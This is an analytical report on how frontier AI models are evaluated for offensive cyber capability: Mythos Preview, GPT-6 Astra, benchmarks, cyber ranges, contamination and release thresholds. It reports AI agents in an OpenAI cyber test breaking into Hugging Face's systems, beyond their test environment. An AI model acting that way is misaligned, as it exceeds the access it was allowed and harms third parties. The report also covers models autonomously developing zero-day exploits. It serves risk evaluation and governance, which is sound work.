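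curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided a harder test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to a more advanced degree than earlier tools. Epoch reads this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have had little to find.

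Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting vulnerabilities, and that its advantage in finding them probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This makes the case for restricting access stronger than the sceptics allowed. Anthropic restricted the model because it could both find and exploit zero-days, and the outside evidence is strongest for exploitation. The evidence doesn't establish that a general release with good filters would have caused severe harm, and nobody tested that.

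### How OpenAI came to call Astra Critical

OpenAI started with a written definition of the Critical level, but it took nearly four weeks to decide whether Astra met it. The company had rated earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. New test results arrived in early August, and on the night of August 6 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day.

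The company then acted much as if Astra had crossed the threshold. It paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks that summer, but for a different reason. Agents in one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of the models involved.

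On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's assessment had changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days, but it hasn't published which results it got in that time or which of them led to the change.

The plain-language explanation also changed slightly. On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra could "develop ways to exploit" unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, says it could "develop new ways to exploit them". The word "new" matters because novelty is part of only the second of the two conditions for Critical, the one about complete attacks. OpenAI doesn't specify which condition it believes Astra meets.

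### Tests without expert help

Some of the evidence came from automated benchmarks. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, though OpenAI suspects that Astra's training data inflated it. A newer internal test, Sandbox Bench, used 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI runs internally. Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one. All but one of the vulnerabilities involved were zero-days. But that software is only one of OpenAI's layers of security, so these successes are little evidence of how Astra would perform against hardened targets.

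The most important evidence came from tests that OpenAI's security experts supervised. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that in most AI-assisted research, a human expert points the model to a promising part of a program, adds ideas, and steers it away from dead ends. In these tests, the experts could not help in any of these ways, but they watched for safety problems and checked whether the results were real.

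Astra received a goal, the source code, copies of the target program and common research tools. It also had web access and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working in parallel. This is a generous setup, though a well-funded attacker could arrange something similar.

The first target was a widely used web browser. In 29 hours, Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a prepared file. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, the version ordinary people use. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

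If the experts had stopped after 29 hours, OpenAI would have counted a success against a weaker target than it intended. The second attempt makes the result much more convincing because it covers the product as users receive it.

The second target was the kernel of an operating system, the core that controls the machine and everything running on it, which OpenAI tested in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and used one to build a working exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would need access to the machine before using the exploit, so it is only one stage of an intrusion.

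OpenAI withheld the names and detailed configurations of both products because users might not yet have received the patches. That is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to check how well protected the targets were. OpenAI writes that its experts supervised "several" evaluations on real targets and describes these two, without saying how many targets there were. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model succeeded on every target or on, for example, only two out of ten.

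### Irregular's results

OpenAI also gave Astra to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills. Its main test, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware that anyone can obtain. Each challenge has a clear security objective, but nobody has planted a flaw or prepared a route to it. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent).

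Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks these results down by difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and they weren't very accurate. Sol did slightly better as the predicted difficulty rose from Easy to Hard, and Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. The failure on all seven Elite challenges is also limited evidence of inability, because a model that could solve one in five such challenges would still fail seven in a row about a fifth of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

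In one of the successes Irregular describes, Astra found a flaw in a widely used open-source database that let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found a way for an app to alter or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Astra also exploited the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for this challenge, so taking over an ordinary user's browser would have required a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

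On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, Astra succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average and Sol in 27 percent. Evading detection was the one skill that barely improved, from 51 to 52 percent on a separate set of tasks.

Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". It added that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI included the second finding in its system card, a few paragraphs after reporting its own successes against hardened software.

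### Were Astra's targets hardened?

The two companies may both be right, because neither defines "hardened" and they could easily mean different things by it. The verdict on the first Critical condition, which requires zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", depends on which meaning an assessor chooses. The companies' test conditions also differed, as OpenAI gave Astra web access while Irregular cut its test environments off from the public internet.

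| Meaning of "hardened" | Relevant evidence | Does Astra meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| A current, widely used product with its normal protections | OpenAI's browser test; Irregular's database and mobile findings | Probably, if these are enough to count as "many" |
| A product in a specially strengthened configuration | OpenAI's operating-system test | For one published target |
| A "fully hardened" target in Irregular's sense | No successes | No |
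| An organisation whose staff detect and respond to attacks | None of these tests included such staff | Unknown |

The first meaning is the most natural one for software. People call a modern browser hardened because its makers have spent years adding protections to it, and a stable release includes those protections. In this sense, Astra clearly produced functional zero-day exploits of high severity. The experts also held back enough to satisfy a fairly strict reading of "without human intervention". They did tell Astra to switch to the stable release, but that changed the goal without helping Astra reach it.

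The published evidence is weakest on whether the affected systems count as "many". OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system. Irregular mentions multiple zero-days in other products but gives no total. Its count of 86 solved challenges can't be used as one, because some could be solved with flaws that were already known. An assessor applying the numerical threshold imagined earlier couldn't find the required ten named systems in the published evidence. OpenAI may know of enough, since it has seen evidence that it hasn't published.

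An assessor who read "hardened" as Irregular's "fully hardened" would have to conclude that the outside evidence counts against OpenAI's finding. OpenAI could reply that its framework doesn't contain the word "fully", and that two capable teams can get different results from the same model. Irregular's failures show only what Astra didn't do in those runs, so they don't disprove a working exploit that OpenAI's experts had checked.

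The September evidence was thinner for the second Critical condition than for the first. The second condition requires a complete attack on a hardened target with a novel strategy, given only a high-level goal. The expert tests began with only a goal, and CyScenarioBench covered whole attacks. But OpenAI's two tests each targeted a single program, and Irregular hasn't published how well defended its scenarios were. In a later AISI test that matched the condition more closely, Astra took over a simulated hardened company network in every run it completed. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that one important Windows protection was off and that no security team was watching.

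OpenAI's verdict is reasonable on the ordinary meaning of its words, though another panel could have defended High on the same published evidence. OpenAI chose the more cautious label, but the sacrifice was limited because the label brought delays and extra safeguards without preventing the launch.

### A withheld model and a released one

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview although it had crossed no formal threshold. Five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had crossed OpenAI's highest threshold. The available comparison suggests that Mythos Preview was the less dangerous of the two. Epoch collected a CyScenarioBench score of 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview, about half of Astra's 59 percent and close to the 27 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High and released.

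This is only one benchmark, and it measures long attacks more than the exploit development that worried Anthropic. Even so, capability alone does not easily explain the two outcomes.

The companies' rules explain some of the difference. If OpenAI had assessed Mythos Preview under its own framework in April, it might well have rated the model Critical, because the model found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers with little steering. That rating would have relied on the same ordinary reading of "hardened" that Astra satisfied. OpenAI could then have released the model once it judged the safeguards sufficient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold, so if Anthropic had assessed Astra under it, any restriction would again have come from a separate judgement.

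Timing explains more of the difference between the two decisions. In April, Anthropic was still working on safeguards for a general release. By September, OpenAI had spent several weeks strengthening Astra's safeguards and believed they would stop the public from using its most dangerous abilities. The two companies may have been following much the same principle of releasing a model to everyone only when they trust its safeguards.

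The outcomes also overlapped, although Mythos Preview was withheld and Astra was released. At first, only selected defenders and testers could use either model for advanced cybersecurity work. The main difference was that the public could use Astra to write software or do research, with some cyber requests blocked, but couldn't use Mythos Preview at all. So the decision depended heavily on whether the developer believed it could separate a dangerous skill from the rest of a general-purpose model.

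### What an outsider could have predicted

Someone who read version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in March would probably have predicted a general release for Mythos Preview. The policy listed no cyber threshold, and Anthropic later found that risk was low in the areas it did list. The same reader might have guessed from the company's reputation for caution that it would hesitate to release a model that could hack web browsers, but nothing in the policy's thresholds supported that guess.

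Anthropic's older policy would have been a slightly better guide, because its wording on cyber capabilities mentioned new chains of zero-day exploits, which resemble what the company reported in April. But the policy didn't specify what decision should follow from such capabilities, so a reader could have predicted that Anthropic would be concerned but not what it would do.

OpenAI's framework made more of its decision predictable. The pause in unprotected work followed from the framework's requirement for safeguards during development. A reader on 7 August could also have known that a Critical rating wouldn't rule out a launch.

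The Critical rating and the decision to release were much harder to predict. An outsider would have needed to know how OpenAI interpreted "hardened" and "many", and when it would consider the risk "sufficiently" minimised. Irregular's results alone might have suggested a High rating. In judging the risk, OpenAI relied partly on an internal report on the safeguards, and it published only a summary because some of the details could help attackers. On 7 August, the published rules were consistent with either a launch within four weeks or a delay of a year.

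Later decisions gave outsiders some precedents. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced another Critical model for trusted defenders on 5 November. GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical, followed in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Outsiders could reasonably infer that OpenAI now releases Critical models and restricts their most advanced cyber uses. But the company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its safety standards, so they couldn't be sure from a model's rating alone that it would be released to the public.

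## Choosing what to measure

A developer that wants a numerical criterion has to take the number from a test, and cyber tests vary widely in cost and realism. A model can solve a short puzzle for less than $20, whereas Astra took 41 hours, under expert supervision, to develop an exploit for the public release of a browser. Cheap tests are easier to repeat and compare, but a high score on one may be weak evidence of the danger that the written criterion describes.

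### Capture-the-flag puzzles

AISI has its own set of capture-the-flag puzzles, similar to those in Cybench, and grades them by the experience a person would need to solve them. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puzzles at the lowest level require a technical background but little knowledge of security, and those at the highest require more than ten years in the field. Solving one shows that the model has one specific skill at that level, such as working out what a program does without its source code.

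The puzzle's author has made sure there is a way in, but nobody can guarantee that a real system has one. No one is defending the practice system, and the model doesn't have to choose a target or use the access it gains.

Puzzles soon saturate, meaning models score too high for the test to separate them. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In a later comparison reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, too close to rank them. By then, every frontier model had solved all the basic tasks.

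OpenAI's results on its own puzzles rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. By the time it assessed Astra, OpenAI had retired that suite and CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with known flaws, because both were saturated. It had used both to judge whether a model reached its High level, so it lost its main automated evidence for that threshold, although the threshold's wording did not change.

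An easy test suite is still useful for screening out weak models. A model that fails beginner puzzles, even with good tools, is unlikely to break into a hardened browser, so the developer can save the expensive tests for stronger models.

### Reproducing known flaws

On CyberGym, a model gets a description of a known flaw and tries to reproduce it by crashing the program. Success shows that the model can use the description to find the faulty code and reach it. It doesn't show that the model can discover flaws itself, and taking control of the machine is much harder than causing a crash.

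Scores on CyberGym are now close together. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 85.6 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version built for security work. On ExploitGym, a harder test of exploit development, the same two models scored about 26 and 39.5 percent. A threshold based on CyberGym would treat them as nearly equal, although GPT-5.5-Cyber was much better at building exploits.

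The highest attainable score is also below 100 percent because, according to Epoch AI, about 5 percent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. Frontier models succeed more than 95 percent of the time when graders accept a crash through any flaw, so many of the recorded failures may be crashes through a flaw other than the one described.

### Exploit development

In two newer benchmarks, the model starts from a known flaw and must write a working exploit. ExploitBench, which Epoch AI attributes to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. V8 runs with the usual protections of a release version but without the rest of the browser.

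*ExploitBench* (2026) awards partial credit for 16 intermediate abilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choosing. Four weaker models, including Claude Haiku and Kimi, typically stalled after causing a crash. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two others typically gained some control over V8's own memory but couldn't extend it to the whole process. Mythos Preview almost always extended that control to the whole process, and in about 18 of 21 cases it then ran its own code. A developer that tracks the tiers can see a model approaching a full exploit before it produces one.

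*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is larger and more varied, with 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It succeeds if it runs code it shouldn't be able to run and a second AI agent confirms that the model used the assigned flaw. In the main experiment, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per flaw, with several standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on.

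| Model | Ran unauthorised code | Did so through the assigned flaw | Succeeded again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's score is 25, 17 or 5 percent of the 898 tasks, depending on the column. Wang and colleagues use the middle column because it gives every model the same job. But an attacker wouldn't care which flaw let them in. In some runs, the model abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and looked for another, which is arguably more worrying than following instructions. A release threshold should therefore also count successes that used a different flaw, and it should use the results with defences on if the criterion mentions hardened targets.

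The mix of targets also affects the ranking. Mythos Preview solved more tasks overall, but GPT-5.5 solved more Linux kernel tasks, 22 to 12. Wang and colleagues consider kernel exploits an especially strong sign of advanced ability, yet ordinary programs make up 58 percent of the tasks. The benchmark doesn't include Windows, iOS or Android, and each task involves only one target.

ExploitBench appeared in May 2026, and by September Astra had scored 100 percent on it. ExploitGym still leaves room for higher scores, but probably less than the current scores suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4 percent on a slightly revised version. Wang and colleagues estimated, in correspondence with Epoch AI, that only 60 to 70 percent of the benchmark's flaws can be exploited to run code. If the true figure is 65 percent, Astra already solves about two thirds of the tasks that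 can be solved (42.4 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.65).

### Cyber ranges

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with access to the network and attempts a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development, finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

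The earlier checkpoint had failed on Cooling Tower because, according to AISI, it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary computers. Its failure therefore wasn't evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment. Failures on ranges are often hard to interpret, because AISI can't tell from a model's progress alone whether it lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

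Success on The Last Ones shows that a model can connect many steps without help. But the range has no defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. A real intruder who set one off might lose access within minutes.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were completing nearly all 32 steps on average, according to The Decoder. Even the hardened range that Astra later took over had no security team watching. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* proposes adding AI agents as defenders and finds that they significantly reduce attackers' success. This could keep a range useful for longer, but the score would then depend on the defending model as well as the attacking one, so a threshold would have to specify both.

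Outsiders have few ranges on which to check such results. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have limited access to open, reproducible ranges with several machines, and that public benchmarks mostly test isolated skills.

### Task length at a fixed reliability

Task length puts weak and strong models on a single scale. AISI assigns each of its self-contained tasks a length, which is the time a human expert would need to complete it. It then measures how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

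In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Task length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outperformed both trends. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

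A developer could use such a trend to prepare safeguards in advance. If its threshold were tasks four times as long as its current model can complete, it would have 16 months to prepare at the slower rate and a little over nine months at the faster one.

The estimates are least reliable for the strongest models, which are the ones a threshold is for. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI couldn't find the limit of its ability. AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of all its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The trend is more reliable. Leaving out any one of the earlier models changes the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates a similar figure of 4.2 months from software tasks tested by METR, a research non-profit.

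The length of a task is also a poor guide to harm. An exploit for a common program could be very damaging even if it is quick to write, and a twelve-hour puzzle may have no criminal use. Reliability of 80 percent also matters more to an employer than to an attacker, who can often try again.

### Supervised attempts on real software

The test that most closely matches a criterion about zero-days is to have the model try to find and exploit one in a current product. Irregular's FrontierCyber works this way, as did OpenAI's expert-supervised tests of Astra. A success is strong evidence because nobody planted the flaw or knew in advance that a solution existed.

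A model's failure against a target is weak evidence of inability, since the target may have had no flaw that anyone could exploit in the time available. Results also depend on the goal. When AISI tried several frontier models on a test copy of its own systems, with the same detection and defences as the live version, all of them found something worth patching. Many models would therefore meet a threshold that required only a useful finding, so a threshold for severe attacks needs a more demanding goal, such as full control of the machine.

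An exploit for one product is only part of an attack. A criminal with a browser exploit also has to get the victim to open a page and then profit from the access. These tests usually leave out both stages, as well as the staff who might notice the attack.

Real targets don't saturate in the usual way because their maintainers keep changing them. But once the maintainers fix a flaw that one model found, the next model faces a different program, and the two models' scores aren't comparable. Irregular avoided this problem by running Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of its benchmark.

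### When the model has seen the answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains the answers to a test. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, and the company suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw from 2023, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to run its own code.

OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39 percent and Sol scored 5.5 percent. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, which it can't have remembered from public reports.

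The drop from 100 to 39 percent probably exaggerates the effect of memory, because the two scores measure different things. On the original test, Astra got full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded. That rule could only give multiples of 5 percent on 20 all-or-nothing tasks, so 39 percent is presumably an average over single attempts. The new test also covered official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws in the new test may be impossible to exploit fully.

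Another way to avoid contamination is to write new programs that have never been public. SRE-Bench uses 19 privately developed programs to test reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. Astra solved 88 percent of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four, so a test can be free of contamination and still be close to saturation.

### Tools, time and money

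Elicitation is the combination of tools, prompts, attempts and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Small changes in elicitation can greatly change a score. On the 20 recent flaws, Sol scored 5.5 percent in runs limited to 300 turns, or rounds of interaction. OpenAI got 11.5 percent from the same model at similar settings with fewer limits. Astra's score was about seven times the first figure and about three times the second.

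Time limits hold back strong models more than weak ones. When Wang and colleagues extended their limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing because it had made nearly all its progress in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. A short limit therefore understates the difference between a model that is safe to release and one that may not be.

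Behaviour that has little to do with skill can also lower a score. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 ExploitGym tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw couldn't be exploited and stopped. A more insistent prompt might have changed this behaviour. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks with OpenAI's safety filters off and made no progress towards an exploit with them on. A capability threshold should be based on results with the filters off, since the filters are a safeguard that the developer should assess separately.

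AISI limits its task-length tests to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, to keep results comparable over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do. On its cyber ranges it allows 100 million tokens, and the best models' results were still improving at that limit. A developer tracking progress can use a small, fixed limit, but one deciding on a release should allow at least as many tokens as the attackers it is worried about could use. If the limit isn't stated, a developer could pass or fail the same model just by changing it.

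### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1, that probability is 41 percent after five attempts, 65 percent after ten and, as in the earlier example, 88 percent after 20.

Twenty attempts may be affordable. AISI reports that a full-length run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so 20 would cost about $1,700.

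Published scores often combine several attempts at each task. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI scored its capture-the-flag suite by the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. If every puzzle were equally hard, a success rate of about 11 percent per attempt would produce the reported 76 percent score (1 − 0.89¹² ≈ 0.75). Anthropic ran three trials of each version of ExploitBench, whereas OpenAI combined five attempts, so the two companies' results may not be directly comparable.

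The formula fails when attempts aren't independent. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 10 percent across ten targets. It might succeed one time in ten on every target, and then 20 attempts at each would probably break into most of them. Or it might always succeed on one target and never on the other nine, and then more attempts wouldn't help. The average is the same in both cases, so evaluators should report results for each target separately.

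Retrying is also easiest when failure has no consequences. An attacker can work on a private copy of a browser for weeks without anyone noticing, but on a live network the first failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. So the 88 percent figure is more realistic for developing an exploit than for breaking into a company's network.

### Writing the specification

To set a measured threshold, a developer needs to write down all these conditions before the test begins. The table shows how a developer might specify a test for the criterion that a model can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems. The entries are examples, and another developer could reasonably choose different ones.

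| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The version intended for release, with filters off and refusals trained out; repeat the test for any later checkpoint |
| Targets | 20 named products, including browsers, operating systems and databases, with results for each type |
| Versions | The latest stable release on the day the test starts |
| Defences | Every protection that the maker switches on by default |
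| Tools | Source code where it is public, standard debugging tools and up to 64 copies of the model working together, all offline |
| Hints | The goal only; nobody describes a flaw, suggests where to look or corrects the model's approach |
| Budget | $10,000 of computing per attempt at list prices, with no time limit |
| Attempts | Ten per target, each from a clean start |
| Scoring | Experts confirm that the exploit works and that the flaw was unknown; evaluators publish the success rate for each target |
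| Refresh rule | New releases for every assessment; new products once models succeed on 80 percent of the targets |

The entries for tools and scoring need particular care, because a capable model may look for a way around the task. OpenAI confirmed that its agents broke into Hugging Face during the ExploitGym test. The version OpenAI used for Astra runs offline and doesn't let the model install extra software. Automatic graders also make mistakes. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, couldn't reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI added a second check by an AI agent.

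If computing gets cheaper or models use it more efficiently, the $10,000 budget will buy more attempts at an exploit next year than it does now. That is appropriate for a threshold about danger, because attackers will also get more for their money. It is a weakness for tracking progress, where a fixed number of tokens would be better.

Updating the targets keeps the test relevant, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The developer can make them comparable by running an older model on the new targets, as OpenAI did when it tested Sol as well as Astra on the 20 recent flaws. Otherwise, a more dangerous model could score lower than its predecessor just because the new targets are harder.

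## Setting the cut-off and the burden of proof

A developer with a complete test specification still has to decide which result is too high and how sure it must be that the model has reached it. A few runs can't measure a success rate precisely, so with only ten, the required level of certainty can by itself determine whether the model is judged too dangerous to release.

### Where a number can come from

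One way to set the cut-off is to give the test to human specialists and choose, for example, the score that only the best fifth of them exceed. This method is easy to explain, and others can repeat it with different experts. But danger doesn't necessarily begin at an expert's score. A model slightly worse than a specialist may be dangerous if a criminal can run a thousand copies of it. A model may also beat specialists at puzzles but be of little use in an attack. For zero-days in hardened products, the comparison is also expensive, because a specialist may work for months on one target and find nothing.

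A developer can instead measure how much time or money the model saves an attacker. This captures uplift directly, but the result depends on which part of the attack the developer measures. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent writing the exploit. A model that makes exploit writing ten times faster cuts those 30 hours to three and the whole attack to 73, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. This model would meet a tenfold threshold for exploit writing but fall well short of a twofold threshold for complete attacks.

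If there is no human baseline, the developer can ask experts what score would worry them. A survey is quick and inexpensive, and it can cover tasks that no person has ever completed. The resulting cut-off is still an opinion, but the experts gave it before seeing the model's score.

Basing the cut-off on a tolerated level of harm is the most principled approach, but the developer then has to estimate how much harm a given level of capability would cause, which is much harder than running a test.

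### The numbers tried in cyber policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined Medium, the second of its four risk levels, by a more than twofold time saving on tasks such as turning a known exploit into an attack or remaining undetected. OpenAI allowed itself to release models rated Medium, so a model could have passed the twofold mark without any effect on its release. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless describe the figure as a mark of high risk, and they say the reason for its removal is unknown. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it dropped Low and Medium because they played no operational part in its work, which probably explains why the figure disappeared.

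The figure was only an example, and OpenAI called the draft's thresholds "speculative". A sample scorecard listed possible cyber results, such as how many more bugs professionals would find with the model's help, but it had "X%" in place of figures. Several of these comparisons would have measured how much a model helps people, whereas OpenAI's automated cyber tests on Astra measure what the model achieves by itself.

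OpenAI also lowered its highest cut-off without using a number. The draft's Critical level required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which nobody could have demonstrated. The current version requires them in "many" hardened critical systems.

Magic's tenfold cost reduction was one of several alternative thresholds in its policy, as Jackson and colleagues quoted it in January 2026. Another describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million for computing, has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This threshold specifies the attacker, the time and the budget, which most cyber thresholds do not, but it gives the probability only in words.

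Meta's second cyber threshold, in the same survey, covers vulnerabilities that would take teams of human experts an average of a month or more to find. Experts can only estimate how long they would have needed to find a flaw that is already known, and a flaw often looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. Meta gives no figures for its other conditions, on speed and cost.

### OpenAI's cut-offs for biology

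OpenAI published numerical cut-offs for biology in the same system card where it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Four tests are for the High level, at which a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. The scores in brackets count every refusal as a success, so that safety training doesn't hide the model's ability.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Where the number comes from | Astra |
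|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Estimated 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.4% (63.5%) |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. On the test of practical knowledge, it passed only because of the refusals, which account for the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions. A reader can see this and disagree with OpenAI's method. OpenAI didn't specify how many of the four thresholds a model must pass, so classifying a model still requires judgement, even with numerical thresholds.

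OpenAI found it harder to set cut-offs for the Critical level, where a model must predict the results of unpublished experiments. For three of the four tests, it used internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set cut-offs of 0.60 and 0.75 on two accuracy scales and 9.40 on a scale of prediction error, where lower is better. Astra met none of the three. OpenAI calls these cut-offs preliminary and expects to change them.

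The cyber section contains no indicative thresholds, although automated tests have them according to the framework. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set a threshold for Sandbox Bench beforehand or, if it did, whether Astra's ten successes out of 22 were above or below it.

OpenAI had only recently adopted most of these cyber tests, so it may not have had time to collect human results. But three of the four biology tests for the Critical level were also new, and OpenAI still set provisional cut-offs for them. It could have done the same for cyber by asking 14 exploit developers, before the test began, how many of the 22 challenges a Critical model should be able to solve.

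### What a few runs can establish

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a test result, calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. When Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the interval was about 7 to 65 percent. The newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10, and the interval was about 26 to 88 percent.

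Neither result shows whether the model is above a cut-off of 50 percent. If the newer checkpoint kept succeeding 60 percent of the time, AISI would need more than 100 runs before the interval excluded 50 percent. The improvement from three successes to six is also uncertain. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 37 percent of the time.

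Failures raise a similar problem. Astra failed all seven of Irregular's Elite challenges. If its success rate on such challenges were *p*, the chance of seven failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁷, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 35 percent. An evaluator can therefore rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that Astra would solve half of all such challenges, but not that it would solve a quarter.

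The same formula gives the number of consecutive failures needed to rule out lower success rates:

| Success rate to rule out | Failures in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Ruling out a 5 percent success rate isn't excessive, because an attacker with that rate and 20 independent tries would succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time. The 59 attempts needed to rule it out cost about $5,000 on a range that costs $85 per run, but $590,000 at the $10,000 per attempt in the sample specification. Showing that a model is dangerous costs much less than showing that it is safe, because a single verified success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes.

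Evaluators can combine a small sample with expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as the result of an imaginary experiment, whose size reflects the expert's confidence. If an expert expects a 30 percent success rate and the evaluator gives this the weight of ten runs, it counts as three successes in ten. If the model then succeeds in six of ten real runs, the combined result is nine in 20, or 45 percent. The real results gradually outweigh the opinion as the evaluator adds runs. With only ten real runs, however, the weight given to the expert's estimate can determine whether the model falls above or below the cut-off.

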